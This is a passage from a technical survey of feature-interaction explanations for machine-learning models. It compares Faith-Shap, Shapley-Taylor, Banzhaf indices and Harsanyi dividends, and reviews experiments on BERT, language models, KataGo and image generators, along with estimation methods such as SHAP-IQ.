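Without the rule that a lone player earns nothing, the game would be a polynomial of degree 2, and Faith-Shap would return exactly 1 for each player and $-p$ for each pair. The rule subtracts $5/110$ from each player's term and adds $1/110$ to each pair's term.

The same rule determines the Shapley-Taylor terms for single players, because they depend only on what a player earns alone. The pair terms must then add up to the full team's payoff. At $p = 0.1$ this is 5.5, so each pair gets a positive term even though pairs reduce the payoff. At $p = 0.2$ the full team earns $11 - 0.2 \times 55 = 0$, and every term is 0. A team of five or six would earn 3, but the explanation doesn't show this. Faith-Shap's predictions are within 0.14 of the payoff for every team of two or more.

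The game suits Faith-Shap because its only irregularity is in the teams of one, which the Shapley-Taylor index relies on. Faith-Shap gets those teams wrong, predicting 0.95 for a person who earns nothing alone. For an analyst who wants to know what one feature does by itself, the Shapley-Taylor answer of 0 is correct. The dividends are exact for every team but hard to use here, because the dividends of just the six-player groups sum to 2,772 in a game worth 5.5.

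A second game has increasing returns. Eleven relatives can each manage a wind turbine, and building several turbines brings a discount. One manager earns 3, because the family already owns a turbine, while $s \geq 2$ managers earn $2s - 2\ln(s+1)$. (The printed formula has the opposite sign before the logarithm, but the reported values fit this version.) From two managers onwards, each new manager adds more than the previous one. Faith-Shap gives 1.20 to each person and 0.07 to each pair. The Shapley-Taylor index gives 3 to each person and −0.29 to each pair, so a lone manager's high earnings again determine the sign of the pair terms. The SII gives −0.12 to each pair.

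### Film reviews and bank customers

Tsai and colleagues also applied Faith-Shap to BERT, a language model they trained to predict whether a film review is positive from its first two sentences. The model was right for 82 per cent of the test reviews. The score $v(S)$ was the predicted probability of a positive review after deleting the words outside $S$.

In "I have Never forgot this movie", the individual terms for "Never" and "forgot" were −0.163 and −0.254, but their pair term was 0.818. The Shapley-Taylor index and the SII also ranked this pair first, with values of 1.077 and 1.166, respectively. In a negative review that calls something the "only good" element of a poor film, the pair term for "only" and "good" was −0.375. For "blown away", where neither word means much without the other, the pair term was 0.283.

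Tsai and colleagues find that the three indices pick out similar pairs, but that only Faith-Shap also gives meaningful terms to single words, partly because a single-word Shapley-Taylor term doesn't depend on the rest of the review. This is a fair criticism of Shapley-Taylor, but the evidence is five reviews chosen because they were interesting. The scores also need care because the main text and the appendix report different values for four of the five highlighted pairs, such as −0.375 and −0.243 for "only good".

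Some of the interactions may come from the probability scale. "Headache" and "instead" both lower the prediction, but their pair term is positive, at 0.396. Tsai and colleagues explain that the two words together lower the prediction by less than the sum of their separate effects. However, the predicted probability for this review is 0.026, so it had little room to fall further. A test with log-odds could separate the two explanations.

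The regression also reduces the number of times an analyst has to run the model. Tsai and colleagues counted the runs needed to bring the average squared error of the pair terms below 0.001:

| Index | Film reviews, 15 words | Bank marketing, 17 features |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| SII | 3,960 | 10,422 |

The bank model was a set of boosted decision trees. The comparison reflects both the indices and the methods used to estimate them, because Tsai and colleagues estimated Faith-Shap with a regression that shrinks small terms towards zero and the other two indices with random orderings.

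### Faith-Banzhaf and the uniform fit

If all subsets have equal weight, including the empty and the full set, the regression gives the Faith-Banzhaf index. Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman studied this version in 1992, before Faith-Shap, as a problem about pseudo-Boolean functions, which take variables that are 0 or 1 and return a real number. Every game is such a function. They looked for the polynomial of a given degree with the smallest squared error over all $2^n$ inputs, and solved the problem for degrees 1 and 2.

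Grabisch and colleagues solved it for every degree. They show that the best polynomial has the same Banzhaf interaction indices as the game for all coalitions of up to $k$ members, and the same average score. Since the polynomial has no larger terms, its terms of size $k$ are the Banzhaf interaction indices themselves. In terms of dividends,

$$I(S) = a(S) + (-1)^{k-s} \sum_{T \supset S,\; t > k} \binom{t-s-1}{k-s} \frac{a(T)}{2^{t-s}}.$$

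The formula also applies to the empty set, so the constant term generally differs from $v(\varnothing)$.

For the phrase, the best polynomial of degree 2 leaves an error of

$$3\left(z_{\text{not}} - \tfrac12\right)\left(z_{\text{very}} - \tfrac12\right)\left(z_{\text{good}} - \tfrac12\right),$$

because this is the only part of $3z_{\text{not}}z_{\text{very}}z_{\text{good}}$ that no polynomial of degree 2 can help to predict. Any term with at most two of the variables lacks at least one of the three, and the factor for that variable averages to zero. At every corner of the cube the error is 0.375 in size. The single words get −2.75, −0.75 and 5.25, the pairs keep 1.5, −8.5 and 3.5, and the constant is 0.375. Without the constant, the terms sum to −1.75 instead of −1.

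These are the errors of four explanations that stop at pairs, measured as prediction minus score:

| Terms | Empty | Each word | Each pair | Full phrase | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 9 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 0.375 | −0.375 | 0.375 | −0.375 | 1.125 |

Giving up the exact total reduces the overall error only a little here, but the choice matters more for large interactions. In a pure interaction of ten features with an output of 1, the Faith-Banzhaf terms for single features and pairs sum to only 0.02. The full input is the only one of the 1,024 subsets with a nonzero output, so it has little effect on the regression. The Faith-Shap terms sum to 1, but they predict 0.65 when one of the ten features is missing and the true output is 0. An analyst who wants to explain the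 output on the actual input will prefer Faith-Shap, while one who wants a simple stand-in for the network on masked inputs will prefer Faith-Banzhaf.

The loss is smaller in the 11-player game. At $p = 0.1$, Faith-Banzhaf gives each player 1.08 and each pair about −0.11, and the terms sum to 5.6 instead of 5.5.

Tsai and colleagues prove that, in games of three or more features, Faith-Banzhaf is the only index from such a regression that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and the group version of 2-efficiency, the condition on merged players. Without that last condition, two numbers remain free when the weights are finite, namely the share of the total weight on subsets that contain a given feature and the share on subsets that contain a given pair. Uniform weights make these shares ½ and ¼. If the second share is the square of the first, the weights describe features that are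 each present independently with some probability $p$.

### Weighted fits for images and captions

*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) uses this freedom for models such as CLIP, which score how well a caption matches an image. The players are image patches and caption tokens, and pair terms can show which words the model connects with which patches. When most patches are masked, the image becomes unrecognisable and the model's response to it means little. A $p$ above ½ gives more weight to nearly complete inputs.

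For "not very good", the error of the fit at any $p$ is the product above with $p$ in place of ½. At $p = 0.8$ the prediction is off by only 0.024 for the full phrase but by about 1.5 for the empty phrase. The terms without the constant therefore sum to −2.56, which is not $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, even though the prediction for the full phrase is good. The single-word term for "very" is −1.92. To get a safer number for each token, Baniecki and colleagues add $p$ times the sum of the token's pair terms to its single-word term. This gives the token's weighted Banzhaf value, which is 3.52 for "very".

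Independent masking also saves computation. CLIP encodes the image and the caption separately, so 100 masked images and 100 masked captions yield 10,000 scores. Baniecki and colleagues report that their sampling is 5 to 20 times as efficient as the usual estimation of Shapley interactions. They cite this as a reason to prefer Banzhaf weights, and say it is unknown whether Shapley weights can be split between image and caption in the same way. In general they cannot, because a weight that depends only on the total number of features present splits into two factors only if each added feature multiplies it by the same constant. $\mu(s)$ does not have this property.

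Baniecki and colleagues found that explanations with pair terms outperformed those with single-feature terms on the image datasets MS COCO and ImageNet-1k. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies the same regression to a biomedical model of this type.

### Other ways to distribute large dividends

An interaction index can sum exactly to the total without coming from a best fit. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) describes linear indices by how they distribute each pure interaction, or synergy. Indices that assign every synergy of up to $k$ features entirely to its own group differ only in how they distribute larger synergies.

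One of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's rules, Recursive Shapley, applies the Shapley value twice at order 2. It treats the Shapley value of feature $j$ as a new game and takes the Shapley value of $i$ in that game. For a synergy of $t$ features, each member receives $1/t^2$ of the value and each pair receives $2/t^2$. Even with a synergy of two features, half the value goes to the single-feature terms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn therefore propose an augmented version that applies the rule only to synergies of more than $k$ features.

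For the phrase, the augmented rule gives ⅓ of the three-word dividend's 3 points to each word and ⅔ to each pair:

| Coalition | Augmented Recursive Shapley | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|
| not | −1.67 | −2.5 |
| very | 0.33 | −0.5 |
| good | 6.33 | 5.5 |
| not, very | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| not, good | −9.33 | −8.5 |
| very, good | 2.67 | 3.5 |
| Total | −1 | −1 |

All the shares are positive, and "very" has a positive term. The rule still has to put a negative weight on some contexts, but its terms never take the opposite sign from a pure interaction. It fits worse than Faith-Shap, with squared errors that sum to 5.7 compared with 1.5. Negative shares thus result from seeking the best fit, and an index can include larger contexts in its lower terms without producing negative shares.

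Other rules use more information than the game contains. In the function $x_1^{100}x_2$ with a baseline of 0, masking either feature removes the whole output, so the Shapley value splits it equally. Integrated Gradients also uses the function's gradient, and it gives $x_1$ 100/101 of the output. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend Integrated Gradients to groups of features with the Sum of Powers index. For the product $x_1^2x_2x_3$ at order 2, this index gives ⅜ of the output to each pair that contains $x_1$ and ¼ to the remaining pair, while the Shapley-Taylor index gives ⅓ to each pair. The values of such an index can differ between two networks that have the same score on every masked input, but computing them requires gradients as well as outputs.

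Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best index exists, because different combinations of reasonable axioms lead to different indices. They suggest using an index that gives large synergies only to groups of size $k$ to find strong interactions of that size, and a recursive index to emphasise interactions of every size up to $k$.

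## Harsanyi dividends measured in trained neural networks

Harsanyi dividends reproduce the score of every subset of $n$ features, but this can take $2^n$ terms. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reports that most of these terms are close to zero in trained networks, which would make the list much easier to use. The group treats the few large dividends as the concepts that a network encodes.

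### From masked inputs to a short list

The group first chooses about ten units of the input, such as words, image patches or parts of a three-dimensional object. Ten units have 1,024 subsets, and the network has to run on each one. The score is usually the log-odds of the correct class or, for a language model, of the next token. The researchers compute all the dividends and keep the "salient" ones, which exceed a threshold that is often 5 per cent of the largest absolute value. To test this list, they rebuild the output on each masked input from the salient dividends alone.

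In "not very good", the largest dividend in absolute value is −10, so the threshold is 0.5 and all five nonzero dividends pass. A threshold of 25 per cent would drop the −2 for "not" and the 2 for the pair "very" and "good". These two omissions cancel in the full phrase, which would still come to −1, but "not" alone would come to 0 instead of −2 and "very good" to 6 instead of 8. A short list of dividends therefore has to match the network's output on the masked inputs as well as on the full input.

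### What holds for every function

The complete set of Harsanyi dividends matches any function on every masked input, even a table of random numbers, because of the inversion formula. An exact match is therefore no evidence about the network, although Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) call the dividends a faithful explanation on this basis in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*.

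One experiment measures how far the sums of different indices' terms are from the network's output on masked inputs. For a five-layer network that detects commercials in television news, the mean squared error is 126 for Shapley values, 182 for the Shapley-Taylor index at order 2 and 6,231 for the Shapley interaction index (SII). The dividends' errors are around a billionth or less, which is rounding error. The SII's error is so large because its terms overcount the dividends.

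The algebra does not require that only a few dividends be large. If the 1,024 scores were independent random numbers, roughly two thirds of the dividends would pass the 5 per cent threshold. Experiments are needed to find out whether few dividends are large, whether the same ones recur in other inputs and networks, and whether they are related to generalisation.

### How many dividends are large

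Ren, Li and colleagues trained networks on text, images and tables, and found that 10 to 100 dividends were enough to approximate the output of most of these networks. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, extended the test to more data sets, including point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in space. They found about 20 to 80 salient dividends per input.

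In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) report similar numbers for newer models. They examined image classifiers, a point-cloud network and language models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 families, with up to 14 billion parameters. The average number of salient terms ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models and depended little on model size. The 100 largest terms reproduced the outputs on all masked inputs with an $R^2$ of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match.

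These counts include a second kind of term, the OR interaction, so ten units have about 2,000 candidate terms. Using 100 of them to reproduce 1,024 outputs is a compression that would not be possible with random scores. But the terms come from the same outputs they reproduce, so the match is not a prediction of new data.

A small number of salient terms may mean only that large groups of units matter little, not that the network has picked out a few meaningful phrases. Ten units give 10 single-unit terms and 45 pairs, so a network that responded to every unit and every pair, but to nothing larger, would have 55 nonzero dividends, well within the reported range. It would help to compare the 100 terms with a simple benchmark, such as the 55 terms of an order-2 Faith-Shap explanation.

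Ren, Li and colleagues also tested the dividends on functions with known interactions, such as $x_1x_3 + x_3x_4x_5 + x_4x_6$. For each index, they took the groups of variables with the largest terms and measured their overlap with the true groups as intersection over union.

| Tested on | SII | Shapley-Taylor, order 3 | Dividends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of products | 0.61 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Five-layer network trained on AND-OR functions | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
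| The same with skip connections | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.98 |

The perfect score in the first row follows from the definition, because the nonzero dividends of a sum of products are exactly its products. In the other rows, networks trained to imitate a function had nearly the same large dividends as the function itself.

### AND and OR interactions

A dividend represents a logical AND, but OR describes some patterns better. Suppose an image classifier adds 1 to its score for "sky" if at least one of ten blue patches is present. Every non-empty subset of the patches then has a dividend of 1 or −1, so this rule produces 1,023 nonzero dividends.

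Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, therefore split the score into two parts, $v = v_{\text{and}} + v_{\text{or}}$. The AND interactions are the dividends of the first part. The OR interactions come from the second part, with present and absent features exchanged:

$$I_{\text{or}}(S) = -\sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{s-t}\, v_{\text{or}}(N \setminus T).$$

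An OR interaction counts as soon as any member of $S$ is present, so the score of a subset is

$$v(S) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{\varnothing \neq T \subseteq S} I_{\text{and}}(T) + \sum_{T \cap S \neq \varnothing} I_{\text{or}}(T).$$

Every term counts on the full input, so the terms satisfy interaction efficiency. If we put the whole score of "not very good" into the OR part, the single words get −9, 5 and 1, the pairs get −3 ("not", "very"), 7 ("not", "good") and −5 ("very", "good"), and the full phrase gets 3. These are the co-Möbius numbers with the signs of the pairs reversed, which changes the total from 1 to the correct −1.

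The formula is exact however we split the score. To choose a split, the group minimises the sum of the absolute values of all terms. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) describes the procedure: each part starts with half of every score, and an adjustable amount $\gamma_T$ then moves from one part to the other for each subset $T$:

$$v_{\text{and}}(T) = \tfrac12 v(T) + \gamma_T, \qquad v_{\text{or}}(T) = \tfrac12 v(T) - \gamma_T.$$

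This rule doesn't always give a unique answer. For "not very good", the smallest possible sum of absolute values is 23. The ordinary dividends reach it, and so does a list with an OR term:

| Term | Dividends only | With an OR term |
|---|---|---|
| not | −2 | −8 |
| good | 6 | 0 |
| not AND good | −10 | −4 |
| very AND good | 2 | 2 |
| not AND very AND good | 3 | 3 |
| not OR good | | 6 |
| Sum of absolute values | 23 | 23 |

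Both lists have five nonzero terms and match all eight scores. In the dividends-only list, "good" adds 6 by itself. In the other list, "good" has no term of its own, and 6 is added whenever "not" or "good" is present. If each term is a concept the network encodes, the outputs don't determine which of these concepts it encodes.

### When sparsity is provable

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, derive a limit on the number of salient dividends. Let $\bar u(m)$ be the average score over all subsets of $m$ units, minus $v(\varnothing)$. The theorem has three conditions:

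1. No coalition with more than $M$ members has a dividend, for some $M < n$.
2. The average $\bar u(m)$ never falls as $m$ grows.
3. Masking does not reduce the average too sharply. For some constant $p$ and all $m' \leq m$,

$$\bar u(m') \geq \left(\frac{m'}{m}\right)^{p} \bar u(m).$$

The proof works with totals. A random subset of $m$ units contains a given coalition of $k$ units with probability $\binom{m}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. If $A_k$ is the sum of all dividends of size $k$, then

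$$\bar u(m) = \sum_{k=1}^{M} \frac{\binom{m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, A_k.$$

Limits on the averages therefore limit the totals $A_k$, which grow at most as a power of $n$, roughly $n^p$ with a correction to the exponent. To get from a total to a count, Ren, Gao and colleagues need to know how much the positive and negative dividends cancel. They define $\eta_k$ as $A_k$ divided by the sum of the absolute dividends of size $k$. If $R_k$ dividends have an absolute value of at least $\tau$, then $\tau R_k$ can't exceed that sum of absolute values, so

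$$R_k \leq \frac{|A_k|}{\tau\, |\eta_k|}.$$

They checked the conditions on three language models with 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions, using ten words from each sentence:

| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that meet condition 2 | 90% | 85% | 87% |
| Average number of salient dividends | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Average upper bound | 198 | 293 | 184 |

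The constant $p$ was about 0.9 to 1.5. Dividends of large groups were usually close to zero, in line with condition 1. However, the comparison with the bound used $M = 9$, which excludes only the dividend of all ten words. The strong joint effects that Deng, Ren and colleagues measured in nearly complete images are consistent with small dividends for large groups, because each such effect is a sum of many dividends.

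The sentences that failed condition 2 had more salient dividends on average, between 43 and 80, but still far fewer than 1,023, so the condition is not necessary for sparsity. Negation can violate it. For "not very good", the average score falls from 1.33 with one word to 0 with two and −1 with three. Measuring the log-odds of a negative review reverses the signs, but the average still falls, from 0 to −1.33, when the first word appears.

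The weakest point is $\eta_k$, because no condition keeps it away from zero and measuring it requires the dividends whose number the theorem is supposed to limit. In their newer version, Zhang and colleagues drop the limit on group size and require the average score to change smoothly with the number of units. Their bound still depends on a cancellation coefficient, for which they have measurements but no theory. The coefficient averaged 0.376 for language models, where it exceeded 0.1 in about 97 per cent of inputs, and 0.247 for image classifiers, where it exceeded 0.1 in about 87 per cent.

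Ren, Gao and colleagues list cases in which dividends are not sparse, including random noise in the output, periodic functions and large OR patterns. Dividends are also not sparse for parity functions. If a network returns 1 when an odd number of units is present and 0 when an even number is, every nonempty coalition of size $s$ has the dividend $(-2)^{s-1}$. With ten units, the full coalition has a dividend of −512, although the output never exceeds 1. Bordt and von Luxburg's nearest-neighbour classifiers had a very high degree of interaction, which suggests that complicated sets of dividends also occur on ordinary data.

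### Recurrence across inputs and networks

Li and Zhang acknowledge that the dividends might be just a mathematical transformation of the output. They argue that meaningful dividends should recur in different inputs of the same class and in different networks for the same task.

Comparing dividends across inputs requires units that mean the same thing in each input. For pictures of motorbikes, Li and Zhang used labelled parts such as the light and the front wheel. In a point-cloud network, the group "light, front wheel, mid frame" had a positive dividend in all five examples they show. They also built a dictionary for each class from the groups that most often had salient dividends. A dictionary of 30 to 100 groups usually covered more than 60 to 80 per cent of the salient dividends in an input. In the newer tests by Zhang and colleagues, 100 groups covered 83.0 per cent for faces with glasses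 and 68.7 per cent for motorbikes.

Li and Zhang compared pairs of networks and measured what share of one network's salient dividends were also salient in the other. The share rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 as they restricted the comparison to the first network's largest dividends. The share was usually below 0.05 for groups drawn at random from all subsets.

This random baseline is too easy to beat if salient dividends mostly belong to small groups. Suppose two unrelated networks each have 40 salient dividends, all among the 55 single units and pairs. They would share an average of 29, or 73 per cent, by chance. A fairer baseline would draw random groups of the same sizes as the salient ones.

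A stricter measure by Ren, Li and colleagues also compares the sizes of the dividends. They trained pairs of networks with the same design but different starting values. For each group, they took the smaller and the larger of the two networks' absolute dividends, then divided the sum of the smaller ones by the sum of the larger ones. For a five-layer network, this similarity was 0.25 to 0.38 on three tabular data sets. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs, raised it to between 0.47 and 0.63 and also made the dividends sparser. A difference in scale alone lowers this measure, but the low values still suggest that networks agree more on which groups matter than on how much they matter.

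Li and Zhang also checked whether a group's dividend pushes the network's output in the same direction each time it is salient. On average, more than 80 per cent of a group's salient dividends shared the same sign. Chance alone would give at least 50 per cent, and 75 per cent for a group that is salient only three times, so the result is most convincing for groups that are salient often.

Their best evidence that recurrence reflects learning comes from networks trained on data with little to learn. In one test, they trained networks to locate a device from wireless signals. When they assigned random labels to part of the training data, the dividends recurred less often and their signs were less consistent. Adding noise to the inputs had the same effect. The inversion formula holds for these networks too, so the difference cannot come from the algebra. In a third test, they coloured all the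 birds blue and all the backgrounds red, so a classifier could rely on colour alone. The networks' dividends for groups of patches became weaker relative to those for single patches.

### Language models and training

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, compare language models that predict the same next token from the same prompt. The models range from BERT-Large to Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and the texts come from financial tasks and Wikipedia. They typically extract 50 to 150 interactions per prompt. In one interaction, "strong" and "spatial" together add 0.87 to the log-odds of "variation". They count an interaction as shared if both models have it with the same sign.

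Newer models shared more interactions. The shared interactions tended to involve few tokens and to raise the score of the predicted token. Interactions specific to one model involved more tokens, and their positive and negative effects largely cancelled out. Lou and colleagues suggest that advanced models converge on common inference patterns and that the unshared interactions resemble noise.

Part of this pattern would arise even if the models differed only by small random amounts on each masked input, because noise affects the dividends of large groups most. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, acknowledges this problem. The researchers' extraction method therefore estimates a small noise term for each masked input and removes it.

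Group size also matters for generalisation, a network's ability to handle data outside its training set. Zhang and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on the test data, and counted an interaction in the first network as generalisable if it was also salient in the second. More than 70 per cent of single-unit effects were generalisable, compared with 33 per cent of the effects of groups of six. Positive effects were generalisable more often (43 per cent) than negative ones (32 per cent). Ten units form 210 groups of six but only ten groups of one, so single-unit effects are also more likely to match by chance.

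According to *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024), a network with random parameters mainly has interactions within medium-sized groups of inputs. The first phase of training suppresses these and larger interactions, and the second gradually adds larger ones again. The second phase coincides with a growing gap between training error and test error, the usual sign of overfitting. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) repeats the finding on further networks and data sets, but cautions that networks learn useful and overfitted features at the same time.

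*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) describes the two phases by how interaction strength varies with group size. During normal learning, strength declines as group size increases. During overfitting, the networks add interactions whose strength peaks at medium sizes, which the paper calls a spindle shape. Random scores have a similar shape. With ten units, the sum of their absolute dividends is largest for groups of six, because there are many such groups and each has a fairly large dividend. We would therefore expect the initial spindle from a network that has learned nothing. The later spindle is consistent with the idea that an overfitting network is learning irregular details.

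### Stones on a Go board

Zhou and colleagues asked whether people could learn new patterns from a network that plays Go better than they do. They studied KataGo's value network, which estimates the probability that White will win. They chose five white and five black stones as units and left all other stones on the board. Between 80 and 85 per cent of the interactions were negligible, but most of the salient ones involved many stones, which made them hard to interpret.

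The researchers traced this to the masking. In real games, the two sides have similar numbers of stones, so the network has seen few positions with, say, five white stones and no black ones. White's log-odds level off in such positions, which shows up as interactions among many stones. Zhou and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting an adjustable amount for each value of the difference between the numbers of white and black stones. The correction made the interactions of large groups much weaker and left more than 90 per cent of all interactions small. But these interactions explain the corrected score, not the network's own output.

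Each position still had 100 to 250 salient interactions, too many to teach. The team therefore looked for combinations of stones that appeared in several interactions and gave a combination $T$ the share $|T|/|S|$ of every interaction $S$ that contained it. For AND interactions, this is the formula of the chaining index.

Professional players then compared the results for 50 combinations with their own understanding, and some matched. In one position, adding a certain white stone to a group lowered White's advantage, and the players also considered that stone a wasted move. They could not explain other results, such as why, in another position, the combination of stones 6, 7 and 8 favoured White by 1.00 while the combination of stones 3, 6 and 7 favoured Black by 1.15. The difference might reflect a pattern that people have missed, or it might result from removing stones to create positions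 that would not occur in a real game. Zhou and colleagues do not test whether studying the patterns improves anyone's play.

### Choices that affect the list

The Go experiment shows how much a list of dividends can depend on decisions made outside the network, such as the choice of units. When the researchers choose ten words from a longer sentence, the other words stay in place, so a dividend measures a joint effect only with those words present. Using labelled object parts as units makes the choice less arbitrary, but few data sets have such labels.

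The baseline also matters, because changing it can turn a pure interaction into separate effects. Ren, Li and colleagues adjust the baseline to make the dividends sparser, but keep it close to the average input. In the later work, the AND-OR split and the noise terms are adjustable too, so sparsity partly reflects how hard the researchers searched for a short list of terms. Their best defence is that the search cannot always find one. For random scores on ten units, an exact match needs at least 1,023 nonzero terms, whatever the AND-OR split.

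A threshold relative to the largest dividend can also mislead. If one dividend is 100 and a thousand others are 4 each, only the first passes a 5 per cent threshold, although the others add up to 4,000. The group used 5 or 10 per cent in most experiments and 15 per cent for Go, so the counts aren't directly comparable. Plots of the dividends in order of size are more informative than a count, and in the group's experiments they fall off quickly. The match on masked inputs is also more informative, because omitting many small terms that add up would spoil it.

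Another problem is that masked inputs can be unlike anything in the training data. Ren, Gao and colleagues reply that a well-trained classifier should handle partly hidden objects. This is reasonable for photographs, where objects often hide one another, but less so for a Go board without its black stones or a sentence without its verb. The average score can rise smoothly, as the theorem requires, even if the network's outputs on many individual masked inputs are meaningless.

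Zhang's group ran all the experiments described here and also designed the extraction method and most of the tests. Replications by other researchers, with units and baselines fixed in advance, would therefore be very useful.

### From outputs to internal features

Dividends depend only on a network's outputs, so two networks that give the same output on every masked input have the same dividends, even if one computes the answer and the other looks it up in a table. Large dividends alone therefore cannot show that a network forms the corresponding concept internally.

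Zhang and colleagues accept that the interactions do not belong to particular neurons. They argue that interactions may be more fundamental than the individual neurons and circuits that mechanistic interpretability studies, because interactions carry over from one network to another and individual neurons do not. But networks trained for the same task should give similar outputs, and similar outputs lead to similar dividends, at least for small groups. Finding the same interactions in two networks is therefore evidence that the networks behave similarly, which they could do through different internal processes.

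In *Disentangling Primitive Representation Structures for Image Generation*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024) study four image generators: a diffusion model called SiD, NVAE, BigGAN and StyleGAN. The units are nine patches of a generated image. The score of a set of patches is a vector of activations in an intermediate layer, rather than a single number. It is the vector closest to the layer's average activations from which the rest of the network can still generate those patches correctly. The OR interactions of this game are also vectors, and each should contribute to the patches in its own group.

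As before, the complete set of vectors adds up exactly by construction. The 30 largest alone matched the activations needed for any set of patches, with an error of about 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of the activations' overall size. In the examples shown, when the researchers added or removed one vector in the layer, more than 97.9 per cent of the magnitude of the change in the image fell within that vector's own group of patches. The change looked much the same whichever other patches the network had already generated.

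The groups recurred across images of the same kind of object. For NVAE, 88.0 per cent of the 20 largest groups in one image were among the 100 largest in another. For the diffusion model, the figure was 76.3 per cent. Nine patches can form 511 groups, so 100 groups chosen at random would include about 20 per cent of the 20 largest.

This experiment changes the network's internal activations directly, whereas masking changes only the input. It shows that one can divide a layer's activations into parts with separate, local effects on the image. The network itself may not assemble the image from these parts, because the researchers find the vectors for incomplete sets of patches by optimisation, and the network may never produce such activations in normal use. The corresponding test for a classifier or language model would be to find the activations behind a large dividend, such as the −10 for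 "not" and "good", and check whether changing them removes that joint effect but preserves each word's separate effect.

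## Computing interaction terms for models with many inputs

The experiments on trained networks divided each input into about ten units because exact dividends require one run of the network for every subset. Ten features require 1,024 runs, but 100 features require about $10^{30}$, which would take 40 quadrillion years at a million runs per second. Stopping at a low explanation order reduces the number of terms for 100 features to 5,050 at order 2 or 166,750 at order 3, but most indices still average each of their largest groups over too many contexts to enumerate. Analysts therefore estimate the terms from a sample of subsets, fit them by regression, or use some structure in the model.

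### Sampling

The oldest estimators draw random orders of the features and average the joint effects measured along them. This is inefficient for the Shapley interaction index (SII), because each order gives information only about groups whose members appear consecutively. With 20 features, one order takes about 40 model runs and updates 19 of the 190 pairs.

SHAP-IQ, the estimator of Fumagalli and colleagues, uses every run for every group. It rearranges the definition of an index so that each score appears once, with a weight that depends on the group:

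$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{s-|T \cap S|}\, w_s\bigl(t - |T \cap S|\bigr)\,\bigl[v(T) - v(\varnothing)\bigr].$$

Here $w_s(t)$ is the index's weight on a context of $t$ features. For "not" and "good", all eight scores have a weight of ½ or −½, and the sum is −8.5. To estimate such a sum, SHAP-IQ draws subsets at random, divides each weighted score by the probability of drawing that subset, and averages the results. Very small and very large subsets are few and have large weights, so SHAP-IQ runs the model on all of them and samples only the sizes in between. The same model outputs can be reused for any index of this form.

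The scores of medium-sized subsets cancel out of the SII's pair total, so sampling errors in those scores don't affect it. With four features, for example, the score of a two-feature subset has a weight of ⅓ for its own pair, ⅓ for the pair of the two absent features, and −⅙ for each of the other four pairs, and these six weights sum to zero. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this cancellation keeps the total exact for the adjusted SII and the Shapley-Taylor index. For Shapley-Taylor, the total depends only on the full input and on subsets with fewer than $k$ features. With 100 features, computing it exactly takes 102 runs at order 2 or 5,052 at order 3. The adjusted SII's total depends only on the full and the empty input, because the corrections for larger groups cancel regardless of their values.

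Faith-Shap lacks this property. In the same four-feature case, two of its weights are 0.3 and four are −0.2, so they sum to −0.2. SHAP-IQ also estimates Faith-Shap's terms only for the largest groups, because no formula of the required kind is known for the smaller ones.

Fumagalli and colleagues tested SHAP-IQ on 50 film reviews of 14 words, classified by DistilBERT, and on 50 photographs divided into 14 regions, classified by ResNet18. They allowed up to 16,384 runs per input, one for each subset of the 14 features, so they could compare the estimates with exact values. SHAP-IQ had lower errors than random orders for the SII and Shapley-Taylor. For Faith-Shap, regression was better on the reviews, but SHAP-IQ was better on 50 artificial games with 30 features and 50 random interactions each, so the best estimator depends on the game.

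Sampling gets harder as groups grow. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, bound the variance of such estimates when all subset sizes are equally likely. For the SII of a group of two or more features, the bound is proportional to

$$\frac{n^{s-1}}{m}\,\max_T v(T)^2,$$

where $m$ is the number of runs. Going from 20 to 100 features thus takes 5 times as many runs to keep the same bound for a pair, and 25 times as many for a group of three.

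### Regression

For Faith-Shap, regression is the definition of the index, so an analyst can fit the same polynomial to a sample of subsets and require it to match the full input. Until 2024 no comparable regression was known for the SII. *KernelSHAP-IQ* supplies one that works one group size at a time. It fits the Shapley values, subtracts their predictions from the scores, and fits the pair terms to what is left:

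| Words present | Score | Sum of Shapley values | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −2 | −6 | 4 |
| very, good | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| very | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| not, good | −6 | −3 | −3 |
| good | 6 | 3 | 3 |
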